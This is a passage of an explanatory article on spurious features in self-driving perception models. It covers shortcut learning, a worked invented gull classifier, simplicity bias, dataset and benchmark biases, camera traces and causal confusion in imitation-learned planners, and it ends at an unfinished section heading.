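# Spurious features in self-driving perception: how driving models come to rely on irrelevant cues, and how explanation methods find them

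## What a driving perception model does, and what makes a feature spurious

A perception model is the part of a self-driving car's software that turns camera images, and often radar or laser measurements, into a description of the scene, including where the lanes run, which objects stand or move nearby, and what colour the traffic light shows. Nearly all such models are now neural networks, which learn from large collections of example images rather than following rules written by engineers. A network can learn to rely on something in the images that has no bearing on the road because it happened to accompany the right answer in the examples. Researchers call this a spurious feature. The reliance can stay hidden while the car meets scenes like those in its training data, and it can produce a wrong answer the first time the feature and the right answer no longer occur together.

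Image classifiers outside driving have the same problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on pasture but fail on cows at the beach, because they had relied on grass to identify cows. It also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The classifier had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

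### From camera image to steering command

Driving software traditionally works in stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the sequence. Sensors collect raw data, and a localisation layer matches the data against a map to fix the car's position. Perception then detects and classifies objects, marks the drivable area, and estimates where other road users are and how fast they are moving. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, planning chooses a trajectory for the car, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. The boundaries between stages vary by author. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, counts prediction as part of perception, alongside detection and tracking (following one object from frame to frame).

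The simplest perception task is classification, in which the network assigns one label, such as "red light", to a whole image, usually with a score for every possible label. Detection adds location. The network draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object and labels each box. Segmentation assigns every pixel to a class such as road, kerb, vehicle or sky. A car needs locations as well as labels, because it matters whether a pedestrian is on the pavement or in the lane. Much of the research on spurious features nevertheless uses classifiers, which are easier to analyse. The results are relevant to detectors too, because detectors also have to label each box.

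The planner chooses the path and speed. In a modular system, it works from the perception model's description of the scene. If that model mistakes a shadow for a stationary car forty metres ahead, the planner will brake even though it is working correctly. An engineer can find the phantom car in the list of reported objects. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that failures in modular designs are relatively easy to interpret in this way. They say these designs are weak where the modules connect, because developers tune perception to detection scores that are only loosely related to good planning, and the planner never receives information the description leaves out.

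An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data into a driving action or a planned path as a single problem. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of conditional imitation learning, in which a network takes a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command and returns the action directly, without first producing a list of objects. Few current designs are this simple. Guan and colleagues point out that many influential end-to-end systems keep an internal representation of objects, lanes and occupied space, and that they count as end-to-end because training adjusts all of these parts to improve the final plan. Commercial systems have also moved toward end-to-end learning. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced the earlier stack with a single network that runs from camera input to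 the car's controls.

The choice of design matters for spurious features mostly because it determines where the errors they cause appear. In a modular car, the error appears as a wrong entry in the scene description, which someone can look up. In an end-to-end car that keeps no such description, the spurious feature directly affects braking or steering, and the only visible symptom is odd driving.

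### Training as the reduction of average error

Training starts from labelled examples. nuScenes, a public dataset from the Boston company nuTonomy, contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore. The scenes include about 1.4 million camera images and 1.1 million bounding boxes (nuTonomy, *Quarterly AV Testing Report 3rd Quarter 2018*, 2018). Each box records a correct answer that the network is trained to reproduce.

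Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th image, $y_i$ for its label and $f_\theta$ for the network, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, often many millions of them. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the network's output lies from the label. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ examples small:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

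The training program calculates which small change to each parameter would lower this average, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. Imitation learning, usually the first training phase for an end-to-end planner, uses the same formula but replaces the label with a human driver's steering and acceleration. Developers often add a second phase of reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as wider safety margins.

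The formula has no term for why the network gives an answer, so a change that makes the network respond to a car's wheels is as good as one that makes it respond to the tarmac under them, if both lower the average equally. Rare cases also have little effect on the average. If one image in a thousand shows a car on grass, and the network has a loss of 1 on each such image, those images add only 0.001 to $L$.

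Developers test a trained model on examples held back from training, normally a random portion of the same collection. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy problem to show what this test can miss. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-back pictures with the same arrangement but no better than random guessing once the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fitted the original pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and no test on pictures of the same kind could have shown which rule the network had learned.

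Geirhos and colleagues use this example to define a shortcut as a decision rule that succeeds on the training data and on held-back data of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically. In ordinary overfitting, the network does well on its training examples but already fails on the held-back ones, so the standard test on held-back data reveals overfitting but not shortcuts.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it encounters in use. It occurs whenever cars change cities. nuTonomy developed its traffic-light detection on Singapore's signals and had to adapt the software to Boston's, according to its *Quarterly AV Testing Report Second Quarter 2017* (2017). Differences in traffic lights are easy to see, but a shortcut can also fail because of a shift in something nobody thought to record, such as how the sky usually looks. Driving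 models also cause some of the shift themselves. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) observe in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* that a model's actions change the scenes it encounters next, so a good score on recorded images is an imperfect measure of how well it drives.

Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues argue that large real-world datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts, because many of the correlations behind them occur naturally. Cows are usually on grass, so a larger sample of cow photos will still show most of them on grass.

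### Core features, spurious features and harmful ones

For image classifiers, *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it, such as fingers for the class "band aid". A network can rely more on spurious features than on core ones. When Singla and Feizi added noise to selected regions of pictures labelled "drake" (a male duck), corrupting any one of the spurious features lowered a standard network's accuracy by more than 40 per cent, while corrupting any one of the core features lowered it by less than 5 per cent.

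Driving needs a somewhat wider definition, because the right answer may be a decision ("slow down") rather than the name of an object. A core feature is part of the thing the model should recognise or is relevant to the right driving decision. A spurious feature is one that the model uses and that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being part of it or a reason for it. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a feature "correlated" if it merely appears with a class, and spurious only if the classifier has learned to use it. Inspecting a dataset can therefore identify possible spurious features, but confirming one requires examining the trained model.

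Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough on its own to make a classifier predict a class when no object of that class is in the image. Let $C_k$ be the set of all images that contain an object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of all images that contain the feature. A correct classifier predicts "$k$" only on $C_k$. In what they call a spurious class extension, the classifier predicts "$k$" on all of $C_k \cup S$. Their main example is the hummingbird class. About 15 per cent of its training images show a feeder, and another 15 per cent show part of one. Four image classifiers labelled photographs of a feeder without a hummingbird as "hummingbird". This error may not lower accuracy on a standard test, because feeders rarely appear there without hummingbirds.

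A spurious shared feature also occurs with a second class, $l$, but less often than with $k$. The classifier associates the feature with $k$, so it predicts $k$ on $C_l \cap S$, where the correct class is $l$. For example, water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, so the classifier can label a fountain with a strong jet as a fireboat. One feature can cause both kinds of error, as the feeder did when the classifier also labeled photographs of bees sitting on it as hummingbirds.

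In driving, a class extension would be a false alarm, such as reporting a "car" wherever a certain kind of shadow falls on the road. A shared feature would mean confusing two real things, such as reporting a tow truck as a road-works van because both carry amber beacons. The narrow definition leaves out the reverse error, in which the model misses a real object because its usual companion is absent, as with the cow on the beach. That may be a reasonable simplification for a general image classifier, but it is a serious omission for a car, because failing to detect a pedestrian away from a crossing is more dangerous than reporting one who isn't there. The wider definition is therefore still needed.

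### Similar failures with other causes

Perception models also fail in ways that have little to do with spurious features. One example is an adversarial pattern, a change to the image that someone has computed to make a model err, often too slight for a person to notice. A shortcut can cause errors in an ordinary scene, without an attacker. The two categories overlap somewhat, because Geirhos and colleagues count as shortcut features certain fine-grained patterns that are almost invisible to people but still help predict the label. An attacker may well be exploiting a shortcut the model has learned.

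When a sensor is blinded, the information never reaches the model. Xconomy's *Self-Driving Cars in Boston Blinded by Solar Glare at Traffic Lights* describes how a low evening sun sometimes kept nuTonomy's cars from reading the colour of a signal. Falling snow can have a similar effect by covering a sensor, as nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report Q1 2019* (2019) notes. In a shortcut failure, the traffic light is visible but the model relies on something else. A second camera or a better lens hood helps with glare but doesn't stop the model from relying on the wrong cue.

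A third possibility is that an object is missing from the training data. When nuTonomy began testing in Boston in early 2017, its cars met flocks of gulls on the road, which they had not done in Singapore. Jalopnik's *Fahckin' Seagulls Menace Boston's Self-Driving Cars* quotes the company's chief executive, Karl Iagnemma, who told the Boston Globe that the car would treat one bird as small enough to ignore, while a flock looked like a big object. The company then trained the software to recognise birds. The model had formed no association with gulls at all, true or false. A shortcut also persists because of a gap in the data, but what is missing is a combination, such as cows without grass or feeders without hummingbirds, and the data may contain plenty of each element.

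### Where the definition strains

A detector that uses the road surface as a cue for cars relies on a spurious feature by Singla and Feizi's definition, because tarmac is not part of a car. Yet cars stand on roads nearly everywhere, and people use context too. Geirhos and colleagues cite findings that people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, though their judgements suffer much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. Neuhaus and colleagues also do not regard every use of context as harmful.

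In practice, a cue $s$ is useful context rather than spurious if its link to the right answer $y$ holds where the car will drive. This means that $P(y \mid s)$, the probability of the answer given the cue, is about the same in use as in the training data. Carmakers call the relevant conditions the operational design domain, meaning those in which they expect the car to behave safely. In a domain of city streets, tarmac is decent evidence for cars, but relying on it becomes a problem if the detector reports a car on an empty road or misses one that has slid onto the verge. The detector can miss that car even when the link holds on average, so the test has to include the exceptions, which on a road are often the dangerous moments.

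A lit brake light on the vehicle ahead is a core feature for the planner, even though the light doesn't cause the slowing that the car must respond to. The light comes on because the other driver has pressed the brake pedal, it is wired the same way in every city, and it gives warning before the gap has visibly closed. A brake indicator on the car's own dashboard is not a core feature, because it lights up as a result of the car's own braking. If a planner learns to brake because the indicator is lit, researchers call the error causal confusion.

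Birds are a harder test of the definition because the same animal can be relevant or spurious. A bird standing in the lane clearly affects what the car should do. *Reshaping Urban Mobility with Autonomous Vehicles* (World Economic Forum, 2018) describes gulls on Boston's streets that did not fly off when nuTonomy's quiet electric car approached. The car detected an object and stopped fully, and the engineers eventually programmed a small forward movement to get the birds to leave. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a test car from the company Avride ran over and killed a duck in Austin, Texas, in the spring of 2026. *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller* (Axios, 2026) adds that Avride paused testing on the roads around the nearby lake.

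A bird's relevance to driving depends on its position relative to the car's path, so the candidate for a spurious feature is "birds in the sky", such as gulls passing high overhead, rather than "birds" in general. Gulls overhead can sometimes carry information. In one port, for example, circling gulls might be a dependable sign that a load of fish has spilled onto the harbour road. But the same sign would not be dependable a few miles inland, and the camera can pick up the spilled load directly.

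### Birds in the sky as an example

"Birds and sky" can describe two different mistakes. A driving model might use birds in the sky as a cue for something about the road, although the birds are irrelevant to it. Or an image classifier that is meant to recognize birds might rely on the irrelevant sky behind them, because so many photographs of birds show them in flight.

The driving example, a classifier that labels the road ahead "clear" or "blocked" and relies on gulls overhead, is invented. No documented road incident has come to light in which birds in the sky changed what a driving model did. The Boston gulls and the Austin duck were on the ground and in the way. The example is useful because gulls overhead are clearly not a reason to stop.

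The lack of a recorded case is weak evidence that this doesn't happen. Self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance sometimes brake hard for no apparent reason, which engineers call phantom braking. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes it in vehicles from many manufacturers and calls the cause a mystery. It also reports that the US road-safety regulator had received 758 complaints about two Tesla models by May 2022. The regulator has since closed its investigation, which covered nearly 695,000 cars. It did so because reports had dropped sharply after software updates and it judged the safety risk low, according to the OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026). Needless braking can still hurt people. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reports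 that hard braking injured test drivers at both companies.

A drop in complaints shows that the braking became rarer, but not what in the camera image had triggered it. People outside the company can't tell whether it was a shadow, a bridge, a reflection or something else. To find out, an investigator would need the recorded images, the model that was running at the time, and a way to trace the decision to brake back to particular parts of the image.

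## How training teaches a network to rely on birds in the sky

The invented gull classifier labels each camera frame "clear" or "obstacle". Its developers have 5,000 labelled clear frames from a coastal road, 90 per cent of which show gulls in the sky, and 5,000 labelled obstacle frames from a city, 5 per cent of which show gulls. The classifier also has a core feature, a road cue computed from the patch of lane ahead. This cue is right in 90 per cent of the frames in each class, and its mistakes are unrelated to the gulls.

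### The gull classifier, worked through

The odds of "clear" are the probability of "clear" divided by the probability of "obstacle". Their natural logarithm, the log-odds, serves as the score: above zero, "clear" is the likelier label. The two classes are equally common and the cues are independent within each class, so their contributions add up. With $g$ for the presence or absence of gulls and $r$ for the road cue,

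$$\ln\frac{P(\text{clear}\mid g,r)}{P(\text{obstacle}\mid g,r)}=\ln\frac{P(g\mid\text{clear})}{P(g\mid\text{obstacle})}+\ln\frac{P(r\mid\text{clear})}{P(r\mid\text{obstacle})}$$

Gulls in the frame contribute ln(0.90/0.05) = +2.89, and their absence contributes ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. The road cue contributes ln(0.90/0.10) = +2.20 if the lane looks clear and −2.20 if it looks blocked. A simple classifier with these two inputs learns the same values when trained on the 10,000 frames with the usual logarithmic loss.

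| Gulls | Lane looks | Clear frames | Obstacle frames | Score | Probability of "clear" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | clear | 4,050 | 25 | +5.09 | 99.4% | clear |
| yes | blocked | 450 | 225 | +0.69 | 66.7% | clear |
| no | clear | 450 | 475 | −0.05 | 48.6% | obstacle |
| no | blocked | 50 | 4,275 | −4.45 | 1.2% | obstacle |

Suppose an obstacle stands in the lane while gulls fly overhead, and the road cue correctly indicates that the lane is blocked. The score is 2.89 − 2.20 = +0.69, so the classifier gives "clear" a probability of 2/3 and the car drives on. On the training data, predicting "clear" in this situation is right more often than wrong, because the lane was clear in 450 of the 675 frames where gulls were present and the road cue indicated a blocked lane. On an empty road without gulls, the score is 2.20 − 2.25 = −0.05, so the car brakes unnecessarily.

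The label depends only on the gulls, not on the road cue. This rule is right on 92.5 per cent of the frames, compared with 90 per cent for the road cue, and no other rule based on these two cues does better. Training therefore did what the developers set it up to do. In Neuhaus and colleagues' terms, the gulls are a spurious shared feature.

The average conceals where the errors fall. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide a dataset into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute, and report the accuracy in the group where the model does worst:

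$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\ \text{accuracy}_g$$

Here $g$ runs over the groups. The gull classifier is right on every clear frame with gulls and every obstacle frame without them. It is wrong on all 500 clear frames without gulls and all 250 obstacle frames with them, so its worst-group accuracy is 0 per cent. A classifier that used only the road cue would be right on 90 per cent of the frames in each of the four groups.

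If the car moves to a town where gulls appear in 30 per cent of the frames of both classes, the gulls carry no information about the road. The classifier is then right on 30 per cent of clear frames and 70 per cent of obstacle frames, which averages 50 per cent, no better than chance. The developers could make the car more cautious by making it brake whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeds 20 per cent. It would then stop for most obstacles under gulls. But it would drive on only if gulls were overhead and the lane looked clear, so in the new town it would brake on 73 per cent of clear frames.

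### Why networks favour the easier cue

The invented classifier follows the gulls because they predict the label better than the road cue does. If the road cue were right 95 per cent of the time, it would contribute ln 19 = 2.94, slightly more than the gulls, and the best classifier would follow the road cue in every frame. A real network might still follow the gulls because of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns rather than complicated ones, sometimes even when the complicated ones predict better.

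Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured this preference for simple features on artificial data. A single cut-off value on one input predicted the label with 95 per cent accuracy. Each of the other inputs predicted it perfectly, but only if the network learned seven alternating bands of values. Small networks trained on all the inputs scored about 95 per cent on test data. Shuffling the simple input reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the complex ones made no difference. When the researchers removed the simple input, the networks reached 100 per cent, so they were able to learn the bands.

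In an image version of the experiment, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and standard image networks based their predictions on the digit alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited this task and found that the networks' dominant components also respond to the photographs. A network may therefore contain information about a complex feature but barely use it in its predictions.

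Simplicity is only one reason a cue is easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, the core feature was right 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent, but the shortcut's signal in the input was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it more. Similarly, a standard image network favoured a large shape over a small one that predicted the label better.

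A stalled car eighty metres ahead fills few pixels. A flock of birds scattered across the sky may fill many more, though a single distant gull would not.

Networks also tend to learn easy cues first, and these cues then slow the learning of everything else. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) analyses a network that has so far learned only a spurious feature, which agrees with the label in a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The network's best score is $\pm\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, a log-odds like the gull score. From then on, the training signal for the core feature shrinks to $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ of its normal size, because the loss on most examples is already small. Gulls agree with the label in 92.5 per cent of the invented frames, so the part of the network that should learn about the lane would receive only about 0.28 of the usual correction.

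In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the networks usually learned the core feature eventually, but they also kept a strongly correlated spurious one. The order in which they learned the two features varied, and when both features built up gradually from simpler parts, the networks learned them at the same time.

More frames from the same two places would not help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that training on $N$ examples favours the model $p$ with the smallest total

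$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ measures the model's complexity and $D(p)$ its average excess error per example. Complexity dominates when $N$ is small, and accuracy dominates when $N$ is large. Their networks had to classify handwritten digits. They relied on a spurious colour at first and switched to the digit's shape once they had enough examples, close to the point the formula predicted. In a second set-up the spurious cue was a bank of watermarks that predicted the label better than the shape did, and there more data moved the networks away from the shape. The gulls are both simple and more predictive than the road cue, so a million such frames would leave the preference in place.

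The training algorithm also matters. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), networks trained with standard gradient descent performed better than those trained with the newer optimiser Muon when a spurious pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright. Simplicity bias is a strong tendency, but its effect depends on the data and the training method, so nobody can predict from it alone which cue a driving model will use.

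### How collecting data ties the sky to the road

Gulls and clear roads end up paired in training data by accident, because test cars gather data where and when it is convenient. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) surveys 78 street-scene datasets. Of the 45 that report how many cities they cover, 20 cover a single city and only 6 cover more than ten. Even when a dataset covers several cities, one can dominate. In the training set of NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for end-to-end planners, 74 per cent of the scenes come from Las Vegas and 6 per cent from Singapore, according to Poh, Rösch and Stiller's *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026). Singapore is the only one of the training set's four cities where people drive on the left, so anything found only on its streets always appears with left-hand traffic.

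Time and weather produce similar pairings. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset for testing how models cope with degraded images, has three night-time scenarios, all of them urban and cloudy. A model trained on such a collection could not separate the effect of darkness from that of city streets. The gull data could have a similar problem with season if the coastal drives took place in summer and the city drives in winter.

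Drivers and cameras are also unevenly represented in driving data. *BATON* (2026), a collection of everyday drives, was recorded on three generations of hardware, and five of its 150 drivers account for 31 per cent of the hours. If one driver with an older camera had recorded most of the coastal trips, that camera's colour tint would appear with clear roads as reliably as the gulls do, and a person looking through the frames would be less likely to notice the tint than the gulls.

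### Why a test on held-back frames looks reassuring

Suppose the developers hold back 2,000 of the 10,000 frames at random. On average the test set contains 1,000 clear frames, 900 of them with gulls, and 1,000 obstacle frames, 50 of them with gulls. The gull rule gets 1,850 right and the road cue 1,800. A developer who chose between them by test score would choose the gull rule, and a larger random test set would lead to the same choice. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which studies robots that follow spoken or written instructions, says that a revealing test has to recombine the cues and tasks that occur together in training.

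The same gap between average and worst-group accuracy appears with real photographs. Sagawa and colleagues pasted water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water and land, so that most birds matched their background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a water bird on land. A standard image network averaged 97.3 per cent accuracy on test pictures but reached 60.0 per cent on its worst group.

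Driving benchmarks have a further weakness: cars pass the same places repeatedly, so a model may be tested where it was trained. Poh and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They retrained three planners that use cameras or other sensors on a split that kept the training and test areas apart, then compared the original and retrained versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The retrained versions scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100, while a baseline without sensors scored 1.5 lower. For the planner with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points where one of the original training drives had passed and 0.7 elsewhere, which shows that the original score partly measured memory of the place.

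Poh and colleagues note that an earlier study by other researchers held out one city and found no drop for one of these planners. That study used partly re-rendered scenes, which Poh and colleagues did not include in their experiment, so the effect may depend on the kind of test.

Testing the gull classifier in a new place would expose its reliance on gulls only if gulls and clear roads coincided less often there. On another stretch of coast, where they might coincide just as often, the classifier could score well again. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) reports a similar problem in question-answering systems, where scores on unfamiliar datasets in some cases depended little on how much a model relied on shortcuts.

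Worst-group accuracy would reveal the problem at once, but someone must first suspect that the gulls matter and record which frames contain them. The group that would reveal the problem also has only about 50 obstacle frames in the held-back set, so even a sound classifier's score there would be a rough estimate.

### Where the invented classifier departs from a deep network

The invented classifier is given two ready-made cues, but a deep network has to learn its features from pixels, so the road cue's 90 per cent is artificial. With enough training time and varied frames, a network might learn to recognise obstacles far more reliably, unless relying on the gulls had already removed most of the training error that would drive that learning.

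A deep network can also memorise the exceptions in its training data. The gull classifier gets 750 training frames wrong, and a developer looking through them would soon notice that the sky was unusual for the label in every one. Sagawa and colleagues' network was right on 100 per cent of the training pictures in every group, including the 56 water birds on land, so a developer would have had no training errors to examine. Its worst-group accuracy on new pictures was still well above zero, which suggests that it had learned something about the birds themselves. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) likewise finds that complex features keep some predictive power when the simple ones work only for part of the data.

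An engineer could set the gull weight to zero in the invented classifier, but a deep network has no single equivalent number. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some blocks of layers in image networks on data containing a shortcut and the other blocks on clean data. No single block accounted for the loss of accuracy. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and the later layers mostly by losing core features.

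Real frames also contain several cues at once that a network could rely on. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars benchmark for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They paired each type of car with a typical background and a typical nearby object, each present in 95 per cent of that type's training images. Only 0.25 per cent of the images had neither. On the coastal road, the gulls would appear with a sea horizon and a wide, bright sky. Removing the gulls from the frames could leave a network relying on the horizon instead.

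## Irrelevant cues found in driving models

One image classifier could recognise a traffic light from the sky around it. The network was not a driving model but a general classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took photographs that the network had classified confidently and blanked out as many pixels as they could while keeping its confidence at 90 per cent or more. On average, the network needed only about 9 per cent of an image. In one photograph of a traffic light and one of a street sign, the remaining pixels showed sky.

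### Sky, kerbs and rubbish bins

A picture with nine tenths of its pixels removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence might mean little. Carter and colleagues checked this by training new networks on the remaining pixels alone. Using a tenth of each picture's pixels, a new network reached 71.4 per cent accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way, compared with about 77.5 per cent for the original network on whole pictures. The remaining pixels therefore contained information about the label. Some of that information may have come from how the pixels were selected, because the original network determined which ones stayed, and their pattern could reveal the label it had predicted.

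The experiment shows that the sky was enough for the network to recognise these objects when nothing else was visible. *Nonsense can make sense to machine learning models*, a news article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, goes further and claims that the network recognised them by the sky, the background or certain edges, whatever else a picture contained. But the network may still have relied on the lamp when the lamp was in view. Testing this would require replacing the sky and keeping the lamp.

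In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) added suspected cues to images of street scenes. The images came from A2D2, an Audi driving dataset of 41,277 images. Their classifier decided whether an image contained a car, and it was right on 97.5 per cent of test images. To find candidate cues, they trained a second network that adds up evidence from patches 17 pixels on a side, so it is possible to see how much each patch counts toward "car". They kept the patches that ranked in the top 1 per cent for "car" even though the dataset's labels showed no car there. Many of these patches came from buildings, vegetation or roadside rubbish. One showed bins and another a kerb.

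The researchers then copied each patch to 198 positions in its own image and ran the original classifier on the results. The share of images without a car that it labelled "car" rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Neuhaus and colleagues call this kind of false alarm a spurious class extension. Pasting in a square patch also creates artificial edges, but patches with shuffled or averaged pixels had a much smaller effect, so the edges explain only a minor part of the result.

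The classifier reacted most to patches in the lower part of the image, where cars usually appear, and hardly at all to patches above street level. Irrelevant cues in the sky may therefore be less of a concern, at least for this network and the label "car". The researchers had chosen images that contained suspicious patches, so the 10 and 20 per cent figures are not error rates for an ordinary drive.

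### How much the background matters for traffic signs

It is hard to tell from photographs of real streets how much a network gains from the background, because researchers can't move thousands of signs to new places. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) therefore used rendered images in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. They built six datasets of German traffic signs, each with 82 kinds of sign and 41,000 training images. In three of them, every sign appeared in a setting where the German traffic code makes it likely, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the setting was random. The datasets also differed in how much the camera angle varied.

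The researchers trained three networks on each dataset. They used two attribution methods, which score how much each region of an image contributed to the output, to measure how much of the positive score fell on the sign. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the networks trained with realistic settings had a smaller share on the sign, so they relied more on the background. The differences were mostly small, and the two methods sometimes disagreed. For ConvNeXt-Small trained on head-on views, the first method gave a share of 65.9 per cent with random settings and 63.3 per cent with realistic ones. The second method showed the opposite pattern, with 54.7 per cent for random settings and 58.7 per cent for realistic ones.

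Relying on the background barely reduced these networks' accuracy. After training with realistic settings, the same network recognised 99.89 per cent of head-on signs in realistic settings and 99.80 per cent in random ones, a difference of about 44 images in 49,200. The signs were evidently so easy to read that the network hardly needed the background. The gull classifier's reliance on the road is a much bigger problem because that cue is wrong in a tenth of all frames.

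Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background is not a fault in itself. Even after training with random settings, about a third of the first method's score for ConvNeXt-Small lay outside the sign. They suggest that the network has to compare the sign's edge with what lies behind it to tell a triangle from a circle. In support of this, a network trained only on triangular signs had 65.7 per cent of its score on the sign, compared with 58.3 per cent on the same signs for a network trained on all shapes. The triangle-only network also had 25 kinds of sign to tell apart instead of 82, which may have contributed to the difference.

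### Traces of the camera

Some cues are patterns in the pixels that are too faint for a person to see. Cameras and image-processing software leave these patterns, which depend on the lens, the exposure and the strength of compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, general-purpose networks that turn an image into a list of features for other software to use. A simple classifier could often identify from those features alone how the image had been processed or which make of camera had taken it.

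To find out why, the researchers recompressed the ImageNet pictures with 22 JPEG settings and tied each class to one setting, loosely in some training sets and tightly in others. The tighter the link, the more information about compression the network's features contained. Its accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link and fell on ordinary ones. The features also revealed more about the camera make and aperture, although the researchers had tied only the compression to the labels. The network had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.

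Links between camera settings and subjects also occur naturally. Among about 40 million captioned web images with camera records, pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens had different typical exposure times. The researchers then drew three training sets of 6.4 million images each, one with weak links, one with links of the usual strength and one with strong links. Networks trained on the set with strong links were the most likely to confuse images of the same subject with images taken by the same type of camera.

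None of these encoders came from a driving system, but a driving model could pick up the same kind of trace if an older camera had recorded most of its clear-road frames. A developer might miss the problem in saliency maps, which show attribution scores as a heat map on the image, because the camera's trace is spread over the whole picture.

### Causal confusion in planners

A planner trained by imitation learns from recordings in which some of its inputs are effects of the driver's actions. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* with the brake indicator on the dashboard. Braking whenever the light is on fits the recordings very well, because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. The rule fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car brakes, so it can't tell the car when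 to start braking. A network trained on images with the dashboard covered has to learn from other cues, such as a pedestrian ahead.

The difference between watching and intervening can be written with two probabilities. Suppose that the driver brakes in 10 per cent of frames and that the light is on in exactly those frames. Then

$$P(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})=1,\qquad P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=0.10$$

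The second probability describes what the driver would do if someone switched the light on by hand. The driver would ignore it and brake as often as before. Training on recordings fits the first probability, but a planner needs the second because the planner's own actions now determine when the light comes on.

The brake light example is a thought experiment. The actual experiments used simple control tasks and Atari games, with the player's previous action printed on the screen as a number. In every case, a network that saw this number predicted the expert's moves well on recordings held out from training. When it played by itself, it either needed many more demonstrations than a network without the number or failed altogether. In Pong, the network with the number had a lower prediction error than the one without it but scored worse.

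de Haan and colleagues also reprint results from an earlier driving study by other researchers, who used the detailed simulated streets of the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989). But it did worse on the distance measure (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions, 6.5 against 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely between runs.

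*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists two well-known forms of the problem. In the copycat problem, a planner that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action. In the inertia problem, a planner that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. For example, suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the log holds ten frames per second. Of the 300 stopped frames, 299 come before another stopped frame, so a planner that always predicts "stay" is right on 99.7 per cent of them but never drives off. The same paper notes that some researchers attribute these failures to the planner's drift into unfamiliar situations and avoid the term "causal confusion". It adds that asking an expert for the right action while the system runs can address both forms but is costly, and that other fixes have so far worked for only one form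 each.

### Plans that barely depend on the cameras

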